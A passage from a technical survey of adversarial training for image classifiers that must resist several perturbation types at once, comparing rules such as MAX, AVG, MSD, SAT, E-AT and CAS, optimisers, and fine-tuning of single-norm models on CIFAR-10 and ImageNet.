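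In their trained networks, robustness to one of these two attack types also transferred very little to the other. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary model had 5.9% accuracy under rotations and shifts, and ℓ∞ training raised this only to about 9%. Training on rotations and shifts gave about 83% accuracy against them but 0.0% against ℓ∞ attacks.

### How far the theorems apply

The theorems apply to an artificial distribution, which Tramèr and Boneh say is much simpler than real data. They hypothesize but do not prove that real networks may be vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that behave like the weak features.

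The result also depends on the budgets, even within the artificial task. In another of their proofs, the ℓ∞ budget is 1.5η instead of 2η and the ℓ1 budget is 3 instead of 2, again with at least 200 weak features. The classifier in this proof takes a weighted sum of the weak features and adds or subtracts a fixed amount depending on the sign of the strong one. It withstands both attack types on at least 65% of examples. With the smaller budget, the ℓ∞ attacker can no longer make the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite label. The ℓ1 attacker gains a limited amount by changing the strong feature, because the classifier uses only its sign.

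On real photographs, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks trades off only partly against robustness to ℓ1 attacks at the usual perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, training on ℓ1 alone gives useful accuracy against both, with 61.6% against ℓ1 and 30.7% against ℓ∞.

Results on handwritten digits are much closer to what the theorem predicts. Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST models with perturbation budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1.

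| Training attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| ℓ2 | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% |
| ℓ1 | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% |

Training on ℓ∞ gave no benefit against ℓ1 and almost none against ℓ2, because the network's first layer had learned filters that respond only when a pixel's value rises above a threshold, such as 0.3. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past that threshold, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels well past it. A threshold works on these images because most of their pixels are pure black or pure white. It would be of little use on photographs, which have many intermediate brightness values, and this may be one reason their trade-offs are milder.

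### Measuring which attacks help or harm each other

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, measured these effects across a wider range of attacks. They took a CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein had trained on ℓ∞ attacks, fine-tuned it for three epochs on one attack type, and recorded the change in robust accuracy against every type. They repeated this for the other attack types. The results form a trade-off matrix with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack.

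The matrix in the main text sums to −0.355, a total loss of 35.5 percentage points across its entries. A fuller version covers 11 attack types and sums to −1.578. Spread over its 121 entries, that is an average loss of 1.3 points. The totals differ greatly between rows:

| Attack used for fine-tuning | Total change over 11 attacks (points) | Mean change per attack (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor noise | +71.1 | +6.5 |
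| ℓ1 | +57.9 | +5.3 |
| ℓ∞ | +30.3 | +2.8 |
| ℓ2 | +19.8 | +1.8 |
| Elastic warping | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Blur | −5.6 | −0.5 |
| Fog | −21.5 | −2.0 |
| Snow | −37.9 | −3.4 |
| Pixelation | −50.4 | −4.6 |
| JPEG | −99.1 | −9.0 |
| Wood-grain pattern | −118.9 | −10.8 |

Only the three norms and Gabor noise have positive totals. Wang and colleagues report that training on a norm helped against most of the other attack types, while training on most of those types reduced robustness to the norms. The effects were often asymmetric. For instance, fine-tuning on ℓ∞ improved robustness to ℓ2, but fine-tuning on ℓ2 reduced robustness to ℓ∞. Training on snow reduced robustness to elastic warping much more than training on elastic warping reduced robustness to snow.

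These numbers are an imperfect measure of how compatible two attacks are. Each fine-tuning run appears to have started from the model that the previous run produced. If so, each number depends on the order of the attacks, and a positive one may partly reflect recovery from damage caused by training on the previous attack. Three epochs of fine-tuning is also very little. Training on pixelation even reduced the model's resistance to pixelation, which Wang and colleagues attribute to instability early in fine-tuning. Their total for elastic warping is near neutral, whereas Kang and colleagues found clear harm, but the two studies used different datasets, attack sizes and training procedures.

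Their explanation for the overall loss is that fine-tuning on one attack moves the weights too far. Suppose a model has two attacks to resist, and the next update trains on only one of them. Let s be the length of the update, g the length of the gradient of the average loss over both attacks, ψ the angle between that gradient and the gradient for the attack in use, and λ the largest curvature of the average loss. For small updates, the change in average loss is at most about:

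**−g × s × cos ψ + ½ × λ × s²**

The first term is the decrease in loss from moving in a partly useful direction, and the second is the possible increase from going too far. Within this approximation, the average loss is sure to fall if s is less than 2g × cos ψ / λ. With g = 1, λ = 10 and cos ψ = 0.5, the limit is 0.1. If the two attacks conflict more and cos ψ drops to 0.1, the limit drops to 0.02. Several epochs on one attack can easily move the weights past this limit, so Wang and colleagues switch between attack types from one update to the next.

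## Combining several attacks in one training run

The proposed rules for combining attack types in adversarial training differ in how much computation they need and which attacked images they use to update the weights. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, a useful rule has to beat the 31.3% union accuracy of ℓ2 training alone. The ceiling would be 52.0% if there were no trade-off between attack types.

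In the formulas below, n is the number of attack types and Lᵢ is the loss on an image after attack type i. Compute is measured in passes. Each pass runs forward and backward through the network, so single-attack training with ten PGD steps takes 11 passes per batch.

### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two rules, MAX and AVG. Both start by running all n attacks separately on every image in the batch. Under MAX, the model then trains only on the version of each image with the highest loss, while under AVG it trains on all n versions.

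**MAX: minimise the average over images of max(L₁, …, Lₙ)**

**AVG: minimise the average over images of (L₁ + … + Lₙ) / n**

MAX corresponds to union accuracy and AVG to average robust accuracy. With three attack types, AVG takes 33 passes per batch and MAX takes about 31, because MAX uses only one version of each image in the weight update. Both counts grow in proportion to the number of attack types.

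Tramèr and Boneh first tested the rules on CIFAR-10 with two pairs of attacks: ℓ∞ with ℓ1, and ℓ∞ with rotations and shifts.

| | ℓ∞ and ℓ1: union | ℓ∞ and ℓ1: average | ℓ∞ and rotations: union | ℓ∞ and rotations: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-attack model | 53.1% | 60.0% | 8.7% | 41.3% |
| AVG | 59.4% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 73.0% |
| MAX | 61.1% | 64.1% | 65.7% | 72.4% |
| Ceiling without a trade-off | 66.2% | 68.6% | 71.0% | about 77% |

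Multi-attack training helps most when robustness to one attack transfers least to the other. It adds 57 points of union accuracy for ℓ∞ and rotations, but 8 for ℓ∞ and ℓ1. For both pairs, MAX is about 5 points below the union ceiling.

The union and average scores for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are close. MAX's figures imply that the model classifies 61.1% of images correctly under both attacks, 6.0% under exactly one and 32.9% under neither. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

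Some of the shortfall probably comes from the training method rather than from a conflict between the attacks. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a system could use these pixels to send rotated images to the rotation specialist and the rest to the ℓ∞ specialist. This system would reach the ceiling for average accuracy, about 4 points above AVG, but the network trained with AVG did not learn to do this. The MAX and AVG models also reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so they lost accuracy only on new images.

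### Weighting the attacks by their losses

MAX ignores all but the worst attack and AVG treats every attack equally. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, proposed a rule that can sit anywhere between the two. It gives each attack a weight wᵢ, where the weights are at least zero and sum to 1, and chooses the weights that make the following expression as large as possible:

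**w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ − (γ/2) × [(w₁ − 1/n)² + … + (wₙ − 1/n)²]**

Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this maximum small. Without the penalty in the second term, all the weight would go to whichever attack has the highest loss, as in MAX. Wang and colleagues argue that abruptly switching the weight between attacks makes training unstable. The penalty pulls the weights towards equality, and the constant γ sets how strongly.

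For fixed losses, each weight equals 1/n plus (Lᵢ − the mean loss)/γ, as long as this makes no weight negative. Suppose the three losses for an image are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.6.

| γ | Weight on loss 2.0 | Weight on loss 1.0 | Weight on loss 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Training alternates between two stages. The first updates the model on the weighted losses. The second runs several PGD steps, each of which adjusts all n attacks and shifts weight towards the attacks with higher losses. Since every attack still runs, training takes close to the same amount of computation as AVG.

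Min-max weighting improved only slightly on averaging (AVG). Wang and colleagues trained two small networks on handwritten digits against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2 and ℓ2 changes of up to 2.0. The fully connected network's union accuracy was 69.1% with ℓ2 training alone, 72.2% with averaging and 73.4% with min-max weighting; the convolutional network's was 84.1%, 84.3% and 84.8%. On the fully connected network, adding a term that favours attacks pointing in different directions raised averaging to 74.1% and min-max weighting to 74.3%, which removed most of the difference between them. These comparisons do not show whether the penalty improves on plain MAX.

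The weights also measure which attack is harder at the chosen budgets. When Wang and colleagues raised the ℓ2 budget and kept the ℓ∞ budget fixed, the weight on ℓ2 rose. If nearly all the weight is on one attack type, a developer may want to reconsider the budgets.

### Choosing the worst step

In MAX, each attack searches only its own norm ball. Maini and colleagues proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which builds a single change and lets it move between the balls. In each round, the attack does the following:

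1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. Take the steepest step for each norm, and project each result onto that norm's ball. This gives n candidate changes.
3. Run the network on all n candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.

**δ(t+1) = whichever of Pᵢ(δ(t) + vᵢ), for i = 1, …, n, gives the highest loss**

Here vᵢ is the steepest step for norm i, and Pᵢ is the projection onto that norm's ball. The final change always lies inside at least one ball, and the model trains only on that change.

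We can use the three-pixel image from the first section to show how the attack switches between norms. This time the budgets are 0.10 for ℓ∞, 0.15 for ℓ2 and 0.25 for ℓ1, so that no ball contains another. Each step is as long as its budget. The middle columns give the approximate rise in loss for each candidate.

| Round | Gradient | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Change kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, −3, 2) | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.50 | (0.25, 0, 0), from ℓ1 |
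| 2 | (1, −4, 3) | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.38 | (0.10, −0.10, 0.10), from ℓ∞ |

In the first round, one pixel dominates the gradient, so the ℓ1 step raises the loss the most. In the second round, the other two pixels matter more, so the attack works better if it leaves the ℓ1 ball and spreads the change across more pixels.

In each round, MSD needs only one backward pass, because all the candidate steps use the same gradient, but it needs a forward pass for each candidate. Croce and Hein estimate that MSD with three norms takes roughly twice as much computation as single-attack training.

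Maini and colleagues reported much higher union accuracy for MSD than for AVG or MAX. On CIFAR-10, MSD reached 47.0%, AVG 40.6% and MAX 34.9%. On handwritten digits, MSD reached 58.4%, MAX 42.1% and AVG 34.9%. MSD was also easier to tune. In their search over training settings for the digits, MSD exceeded 50% union accuracy in about 40% of the configurations, while MAX exceeded 40% in only a tenth of them.

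MSD's advantage over MAX on CIFAR-10 disappeared when Croce and Hein trained the same kind of network, a PreAct ResNet-18, with each rule. MAX reached 44.0%, MSD 43.9% and AVG 40.1%. (Their stronger attacks also lowered the score of the original MSD model.) The 12-point deficit that Maini and colleagues found for MAX therefore seems to reflect the training settings more than the rule. MSD may still be the safer choice for a developer who cannot do many trial runs.

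### Drawing one attack per batch

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which Madaan, Shin and Hwang introduced alongside their noise generator, is the simplest rule for combining attacks. For each batch, the developer picks one attack type at random, runs only that attack and updates the model's weights using the resulting examples.

**SAT: draw i from 1, …, n with equal probability, then take one training step on Lᵢ**

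This takes 11 passes per batch, the same as single-attack training, however many attack types there are.

For a given set of model weights, the expected SAT update equals the AVG update, because SAT uses each attack's gradient with probability 1/n. Both methods therefore optimize the same objective, but SAT uses a noisier estimate of the gradient and, with three attacks, needs a third of the computation. If the noise does little harm, SAT should do about as well as AVG.

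E-AT, a variant from Croce and Hein, also draws one attack per batch, but it draws only from ℓ∞ and ℓ1 and is more likely to pick the one the model is currently less robust to.

### The rules compared on one network

Croce and Hein trained a WideResNet-28-10 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with each rule, using the usual budgets. The last row gives the accuracy of each single-attack model on the attack it was trained against, and the upper limits that follow from those accuracies.

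| Rule | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 80.5% | 45.9% | 66.7% | 55.9% | 56.2% | 45.7% | 925 |
| AVG | 82.5% | 45.4% | 68.0% | 55.0% | 56.1% | 45.1% | 2,771 |
| MAX | 79.9% | 48.4% | 65.3% | 50.2% | 54.6% | 47.4% | 2,479 |
| MSD | 80.6% | 48.0% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 55.1% | 46.9% | 1,554 |
| E-AT | 79.9% | 46.6% | 66.2% | 56.0% | 56.3% | 46.4% | 921 |
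| Specialists | 82.6–88.2% | 52.0% | 70.9% | 61.6% | 61.5% | 52.0% | 922–949 |

All five rules beat every specialist on union accuracy by at least 13 points, and they differ from one another by at most 2.3. The standard deviations across runs range from 0.1 points for MSD to 1.1 for AVG, so the ranking of neighbouring rules is uncertain. (The noise-generator method MNG-AC reached 43.3% in the same comparison, at 1,500 seconds per epoch.)

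The rules differ much more clearly in compute. SAT closes 14.4 of the 20.7 points between the best specialist and the ceiling, with no extra compute per epoch. MAX closes 16.1 points but takes 2.7 times as long, or about 21 hours instead of about 8 for 30 epochs on one graphics card. AVG takes three times as long as SAT. Its accuracy is nearly identical, which is consistent with the argument about expected updates, although its clean accuracy is 2 points higher.

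On the smaller PreAct ResNet-18, MAX has a bigger lead, with 44.0% union accuracy against 42.4% for E-AT and 40.4% for SAT. The extra attacks may therefore help more on a small network, where they also need less compute. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two networks, each trained with different losses and schedules.

MAX gets its higher union accuracy by concentrating on ℓ∞. Nearly every image that withstands the ℓ∞ attack at these budgets also withstands the other two, so the union score is within about a point of the ℓ∞ score in every row. When Croce and Hein recorded which attack gave the highest loss during MAX training on the smaller network, it was usually ℓ∞. The ℓ1 attack gave the highest loss three to four times less often, and ℓ2 almost never did. MAX therefore uses about a third of its attack computation on ℓ2 examples that it discards, which is one reason E-AT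 leaves ℓ2 out.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to AVG, MAX and MSD, the rules that need more compute. Croce and Hein trained them with older attacks that use fixed step sizes, but trained SAT, E-AT and the specialists with APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Better attacks might raise the scores of AVG, MAX and MSD. But every model trained for the same number of epochs, so SAT and E-AT had far less compute than MAX and might have improved with more.

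### When a specialist is still the right choice

Multi-attack training lowers accuracy under every individual attack. Compared with the specialists, MAX loses 3.6 points under ℓ∞, 5.6 under ℓ2 and 11.4 under ℓ1. Its clean accuracy is 79.9%, against 82.6% for the ℓ∞ specialist and 88.2% for the ℓ2 specialist. But its union accuracy is 47.4%, against 9.1% for the ℓ∞ specialist and 31.3% for the ℓ2 specialist.

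If the attacker really can use only one norm, the specialist is better on all counts. Developers are rarely certain of this, so it helps to calculate how certain they need to be. Suppose that a share q of attackers can choose freely among the three norms and the rest can use only the specialist's own norm. MAX then has the higher expected accuracy if q exceeds:

**loss on the specialist's own attack / (that loss + gain in union accuracy)**

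| Specialist | Points lost on its own attack by switching to MAX | Union points gained | Break-even share of free attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3.6 | 38.3 | 9% |
| ℓ2 | 5.6 | 16.1 | 26% |
| ℓ1 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 41% |

An ℓ∞ specialist is therefore a poor choice unless the developer is at least 91% sure that attackers will keep to small changes in every pixel. The case for an ℓ1 specialist looks stronger, but mainly because MAX is weak on ℓ1. E-AT loses only 5.6 points to the specialist under ℓ1, and using it instead of MAX lowers that break-even share to 26%.

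Clean accuracy also matters if attacks are uncommon. Even when every attacker can choose freely which attack to use, the ℓ2 specialist classifies more images correctly overall than MAX unless attackers alter more than about a third of them. This comparison counts every error equally, so it is wrong for a system in which a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

A developer who cares only about average robust accuracy gains less from E-AT. Compared with ℓ1 training, it raises that average by 3.8 points from 52.5% for about the same compute, but lowers clean accuracy from 83.7% to 79.9%.

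### Choosing among 21 attacks

Running every attack on every batch is impractical when there are many attack types. Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), which first appeared in November 2025, draws one attack per batch from a list of 21 and adjusts the probabilities during training. The list has the three norm attacks, 17 others such as fog, blur and JPEG, and one that uses a model of human perception. CAS comes from Wang and colleagues, who also produced the trade-off matrix in the previous section but are a different group from the one that proposed min-max weighting.

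CAS treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each attack type is a machine, and its payoff is the improvement in robustness from training on it. Before each batch, CAS estimates a reward for every attack from two sources:

- The first is how fast the attack's own loss has been falling. CAS fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss over the attack's most recent batches, and a steeper fall earns a higher reward.
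- The second is the effect on other attacks. Suppose the loss under fog fell from 1.5 to 1.2 between two fog batches, and 4 of the 10 batches in that interval used ℓ∞. The logarithm of 1.5/1.2 is 0.22, so ℓ∞ gets four-tenths of that, or 0.09, as credit. If the fog loss had risen, the credit would be negative.

CAS then converts the reward into a score:

**score = exp(α × reward) + √(2 × ln N / Nᵥ)**

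N is the total number of selections so far, Nᵥ is the number for this attack, and α is a constant that Wang and colleagues set to 10. The probability of selecting an attack is proportional to its score times an importance weight chosen by the developer.

The second term keeps CAS from neglecting attacks it has rarely used. After 2,100 selections, it adds 0.39 to the score of an attack used 100 times and 0.78 to that of an attack used 25 times. If two attacks have each been used 100 times, one with a reward of 0.05 scores 2.04 and one with a reward of −0.05 scores 1.00, so CAS draws the first about twice as often.

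Wang and colleagues compared CAS with other rules, including PCGrad, which computes the gradients for all the attacks and removes the parts that conflict. With each rule, they spent ten epochs fine-tuning PreAct ResNet-18 models that already had some robustness to one norm. The accuracies below are weighted averages over the 21 attacks. On the two CIFAR datasets, each norm counts six times as much as any other attack. Snow, blur and fog have the extra weight on SVHN.

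| | SAT | E-AT | AVG | PCGrad | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.4% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 52.1% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.5% | 27.6% | 27.4% | 28.1% | 28.0% |
| SVHN | 55.9% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| Average time (seconds) | 2,387 | 2,391 | 47,241 | 47,824 | 2,408 |

CAS nearly matches or slightly beats PCGrad in a twentieth of the time, but most of the time saved comes from drawing one attack per batch, which SAT also does. Compared with SAT, CAS gains 0.4 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on SVHN, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points across five runs. It also gains about 0.6 points of clean accuracy on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, its average over the three norms is lower than SAT's (52.9% against 53.8%), so its overall gain there comes from the other attacks.

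It is also unclear how much the reward contributes. On CIFAR-10, lowering α from 10 to 1 makes the choice of attack depend much less on the reward, but it changed the average only from 51.8% to 51.7%, possibly because the credit for effects on other attacks is crude. Two attacks used equally often in an interval get the same credit, even if one helped and the other did harm.

The evaluation does not include union accuracy, so it does not measure how these models would fare against an attacker who can choose any of the 21 attacks. For a developer who already uses SAT with many attack types, switching to CAS adds little overhead, and the expected benefit is small.

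### The choice of optimiser

The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, can affect the result as much as the rule for combining attacks. Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) compares SGD with two alternatives, AdamW and Muon. AdamW scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon treats a layer's update as a matrix and replaces it with an approximately orthogonal one, so that no direction in the layer changes much more than the others.

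They drew either ℓ∞ or ℓ1 for each batch, as E-AT does, and trained for 100 epochs. The table gives union accuracy over all three norms, first for the checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ accuracy during training and then for the final one. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers.

| Dataset and network | SGD: best, final | AdamW: best, final | Muon: best, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 40.4%, 35.1% | 36.5%, 32.4% | 39.3%, 37.8% |
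| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 37.7%, 31.4% | 37.2%, 35.0% | 37.9%, 37.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20 | 36.5%, 33.3% | 34.7%, 34.6% | 39.2%, 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 29.6%, 24.8% | 12.0%, 13.5% | 27.0%, 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L | 32.5%, 26.6% | 11.2%, 10.6% | 28.2%, 21.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20.2%, 7.8% | 2.5%, 6.4% | 16.2%, 2.5% |

At the best checkpoint, Muon beats AdamW on every network, by a wide margin on the transformers and ImageNet. It clearly beats SGD only on the largest WideResNet, and does worse than SGD on the smallest network, both transformers, and ImageNet.

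Even the lead on the WideResNet is doubtful, because SGD seems to have done unusually badly in these runs. Its union accuracy falls as the convolutional networks get larger, and its 37.7% on the WideResNet-34-10 is well below the 46.4% that Croce and Hein got from E-AT on a smaller WideResNet. Yan and colleagues give an initial learning rate of 1.0 for these networks, at least ten times the highest rate Croce and Hein used, which may explain part of the difference.

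Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a fourth optimiser, did better than Muon. It briefly moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss and computes the update from there. On the WideResNet-34-10, SAM reached 40.6% union accuracy at the best checkpoint and 40.5% at the end of training. It needs a second backward pass for each weight update, but the attack takes up most of the computation, so training took only about 12% longer than with Muon in the run for which Yan and colleagues give times.

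The drop in accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one is often larger than the difference between optimisers. When the largest WideResNet was trained with Muon, its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1% late in training, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%. Monitoring ℓ∞ accuracy alone would have missed most of the damage, so developers using multi-attack training should regularly measure union accuracy on held-out images and keep the checkpoint that scores best.

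## Starting from a model trained on one attack

Training a large network from scratch to resist several attack types can take weeks. In Croce and Hein's experiments, one epoch of adversarial training on a WideResNet-70-16 with extra images took more than 10,000 seconds, so 100 epochs would take over 11 days. But other groups have published many models trained on a single norm, and Croce and Hein showed that fine-tuning such a model on other attacks for a few epochs can make it resist attacks in all three norms. This fine-tuning is the main use of E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training), their rule that randomly picks ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attacks for each batch.

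### Why E-AT leaves out ℓ2 attacks

The linear classifier from an earlier section shows why two norms might be enough. An attack succeeds if it pushes the weighted total of the input values past zero. Let m be the total's distance from zero, M the largest absolute weight and S the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ1 attacker can shift the total by at most ε₁ × M, and the ℓ∞ attacker by at most ε∞ × S. If the classifier withstands both, M is less than m/ε₁ and S is less than m/ε∞.

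The ℓ2 attacker can shift the total by the ℓ2 budget times the Euclidean length of the list of weights. Each squared weight is at most M times its own absolute value, so the squared length is at most M × S. The length itself is therefore less than m/√(ε₁ × ε∞), and the ℓ2 attack must fail if its budget is no larger than:

**√(ε₁ × ε∞) = √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61**

Croce and Hein reach this result through geometry. As an earlier section showed, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls together cover ℓ2 changes only up to a length of about 0.22, well short of the usual budget of 0.5. But if a linear classifier withstands two changes, it also withstands any weighted average of them, because the average shifts the total by the average amount. It is therefore safe throughout the convex hull of the two balls, which is the set of all such averages. The exact radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull is:

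**ε₁ / √(k − α + α²), where k = ε₁/ε∞ and α is the fractional part of k**

Here k is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the radius is 12/√382.25, or 0.614 (the paper gives 0.6178, a small arithmetic error). The radius is above 0.5, so a linear classifier gains nothing from also training on ℓ2 attacks.

For a deep network, this is only a rule of thumb. A network with ReLU activations is linear within small regions of the input space, but an attack can move the image into another region, where different weights apply. Croce and Hein conjecture that the result still holds approximately and offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that MSD almost never picked an ℓ2 step during training, just as MAX almost never picked the ℓ2 attack.

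In the second, more direct test, they fine-tuned the same network with several pairs of budgets, from 4/255 and 24 to 16/255 and 6, all with the same product. The hull therefore has the same ℓ2 radius for every pair, while the radius from the two balls alone falls from 0.44 to 0.13. The resulting models had similar accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of every size, as expected if the hull determines ℓ2 robustness.

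By the same rule, E-AT should do worse against ℓ2 attacks when the ℓ2 budget exceeds the radius. On handwritten digits, budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞ and 10 for ℓ1 give a radius of about 1.7, less than the ℓ2 budget of 2. E-AT reached 56.4% accuracy under ℓ2, against 65.7% for SAT, which trains on all three norms. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) raised the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 to 1.5 and found a similar gap, with 25.5% for E-AT against 35.7% for MAX.

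A radius that is slightly too small may not affect union accuracy. When Jiang and Singh used an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, E-AT had 47.3% accuracy under ℓ2 and 41.0% under ℓ∞. ℓ∞ was still the harder attack, so union accuracy was 40.3%, almost the same as with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. A developer can check the rule before training by multiplying the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets and taking the square root. For the ImageNet budgets of 4/255 and 255, the result is 2, the ℓ2 budget that Croce and Hein chose.

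### Choosing between the two attacks

To favour the attack that the model resists less well, E-AT keeps a running average of the error rate under each attack during training and draws the next one with probability:

**probability of ℓ1 = error under ℓ1 / (error under ℓ1 + error under ℓ∞)**

Suppose an ℓ∞-trained model starts with an error of 90% under ℓ1 and 50% under ℓ∞. About 64% of the batches then use ℓ1, and this share falls towards half as the model improves. The rule adds no computation, because the averages come from attacks that training runs anyway. Its gain over drawing the two norms equally often is small. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned ResNet-18 models, the rule made no difference to union accuracy for the ℓ∞-trained one, and added 0.5 points for the ℓ2-trained one and 0.7 for the ℓ1-trained one.

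### What a few epochs achieve

Croce and Hein fine-tuned published models for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Each cell gives accuracy before and after.

| Dataset and network | First trained on | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ | 65.6% → 54.3% | 66.9% → 78.2% | 8.1% → 58.3% | 8.1% → 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ2 | 43.1% → 51.9% | 81.7% → 79.2% | 34.6% → 58.8% | 32.4% → 49.7% |
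| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | clean images | 0.0% → 29.9% | 0.0% → 50.1% | 0.0% → 38.5% | 0.0% → 29.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 29.8% → 27.3% | 17.7% → 41.1% | 0.0% → 24.0% | 0.0% → 21.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 25.0% → 26.7% | 40.5% → 41.0% | 14.0% → 25.4% | 13.5% → 23.1% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | ℓ∞ | 41.7% → 36.4% | 45.3% → 51.3% | 2.7% → 28.4% | 2.7% → 26.7% |

The ℓ∞-trained WideResNet gained 43 points of union accuracy and lost 11 points under ℓ∞. Its final union accuracy of 51.2% is higher than the best from-scratch result in the previous section (47.4%), but the network is larger and was trained on extra images. The three epochs took a little over eight hours.

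One epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet took about 13.5 hours and lowered clean accuracy from 62.9% to 58.0% for the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 and from 72.8% to 68.0% for XCiT-S. These ImageNet results may be somewhat optimistic. When Jiang and Singh repeated the fine-tuning and tested on the whole test set, union accuracy was 17.8% for the ResNet-50 and 23.4% for XCiT-S.

Fine-tuning works much less well on a model that starts with no robustness. Three epochs took the ordinary ResNet-18 to only 29.8% union accuracy and cut its clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6%. After 15 epochs it had 40.0% union and 76.0% clean accuracy, while the same network with earlier ℓ∞ training reached 43.2% and 84.6%.

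### Which rule and which starting model

Other rules besides E-AT also work for fine-tuning. Croce and Hein fine-tuned PreAct ResNet-18 models for three epochs with each of the five rules from the previous section, and also trained the same network from scratch for 80 epochs. The table gives union accuracy.

| Rule | From scratch | From ℓ∞ | From ℓ2 | From ℓ1 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
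| SAT | 40.4% | 41.0% | 37.2% | 38.2% | 161 |
| AVG | 40.1% | 40.6% | 36.8% | 38.5% | 479 |
| MAX | 44.0% | 42.2% | 40.0% | 41.5% | 466 |
| MSD | 43.9% | 42.6% | 39.0% | 41.5% | 306 |
| E-AT | 42.4% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 40.3% | 160 |

Fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained model for three epochs with SAT, AVG or E-AT works about as well as full training with the same method. MAX and MSD lose between one and two points, which leaves them level with E-AT, but they take two to three times as long. E-AT fine-tuning takes eight minutes here, against about three and a half hours from scratch. This saves time only if the developer already has the single-attack model, since training one from scratch takes about as long as training with E-AT from scratch.

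The best starting model is usually one that already resists the hardest attack. On CIFAR-10 that attack is ℓ∞, and the ℓ∞-trained model gives the best result under every rule. On ImageNet, where the large budget makes ℓ1 the hardest, the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 did better than the ℓ∞-trained ones because it already had some resistance to ℓ1. The choice of starting model matters less with larger networks and longer training. The three public CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s, trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and perceptual attacks, started up to 23 points apart in union accuracy, and three epochs of E-AT brought them to 43.4%, 41.7% and 42.3%.

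### Moving from one norm to another

The same short training can also adapt a model trained on one attack to a different single attack. After three epochs on ℓ1 alone, the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 had 70.2% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, almost ten points above the best earlier result, which came from a much smaller network trained without extra images. Three epochs on ℓ2 instead gave 80.0% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, close to the 81.7% of a model trained on ℓ2 throughout.

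But the model quickly loses much of the robustness it had. Accuracy under ℓ∞ fell from 65.6% to 33.9% after the ℓ1 training and to 47.4% after the ℓ2 training. Three epochs of ℓ∞ training cut the ℓ2-trained model's accuracy under ℓ1 from 34.6% to 11.4%. E-AT limits this loss by mixing ℓ∞ batches with ℓ1 batches, but its accuracy under ℓ∞ still drops by 11 points, which suggests the method could be improved.

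### Holding on to the first kind of robustness

RAMP, the method of Jiang and Singh, tries to reduce that loss by making the model give similar answers to both attacked versions of an image. It first picks the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, these are ℓ∞ and ℓ1. For each batch, fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained model then works as follows:

1. Run both attacks on every image.
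2. Compute the loss on whichever version has the higher loss, as MAX does.
3. Find the images that the model still classifies correctly under ℓ∞.
4. For those images, add a penalty that grows as the prediction for the ℓ1 version moves away from the prediction for the ℓ∞ version.

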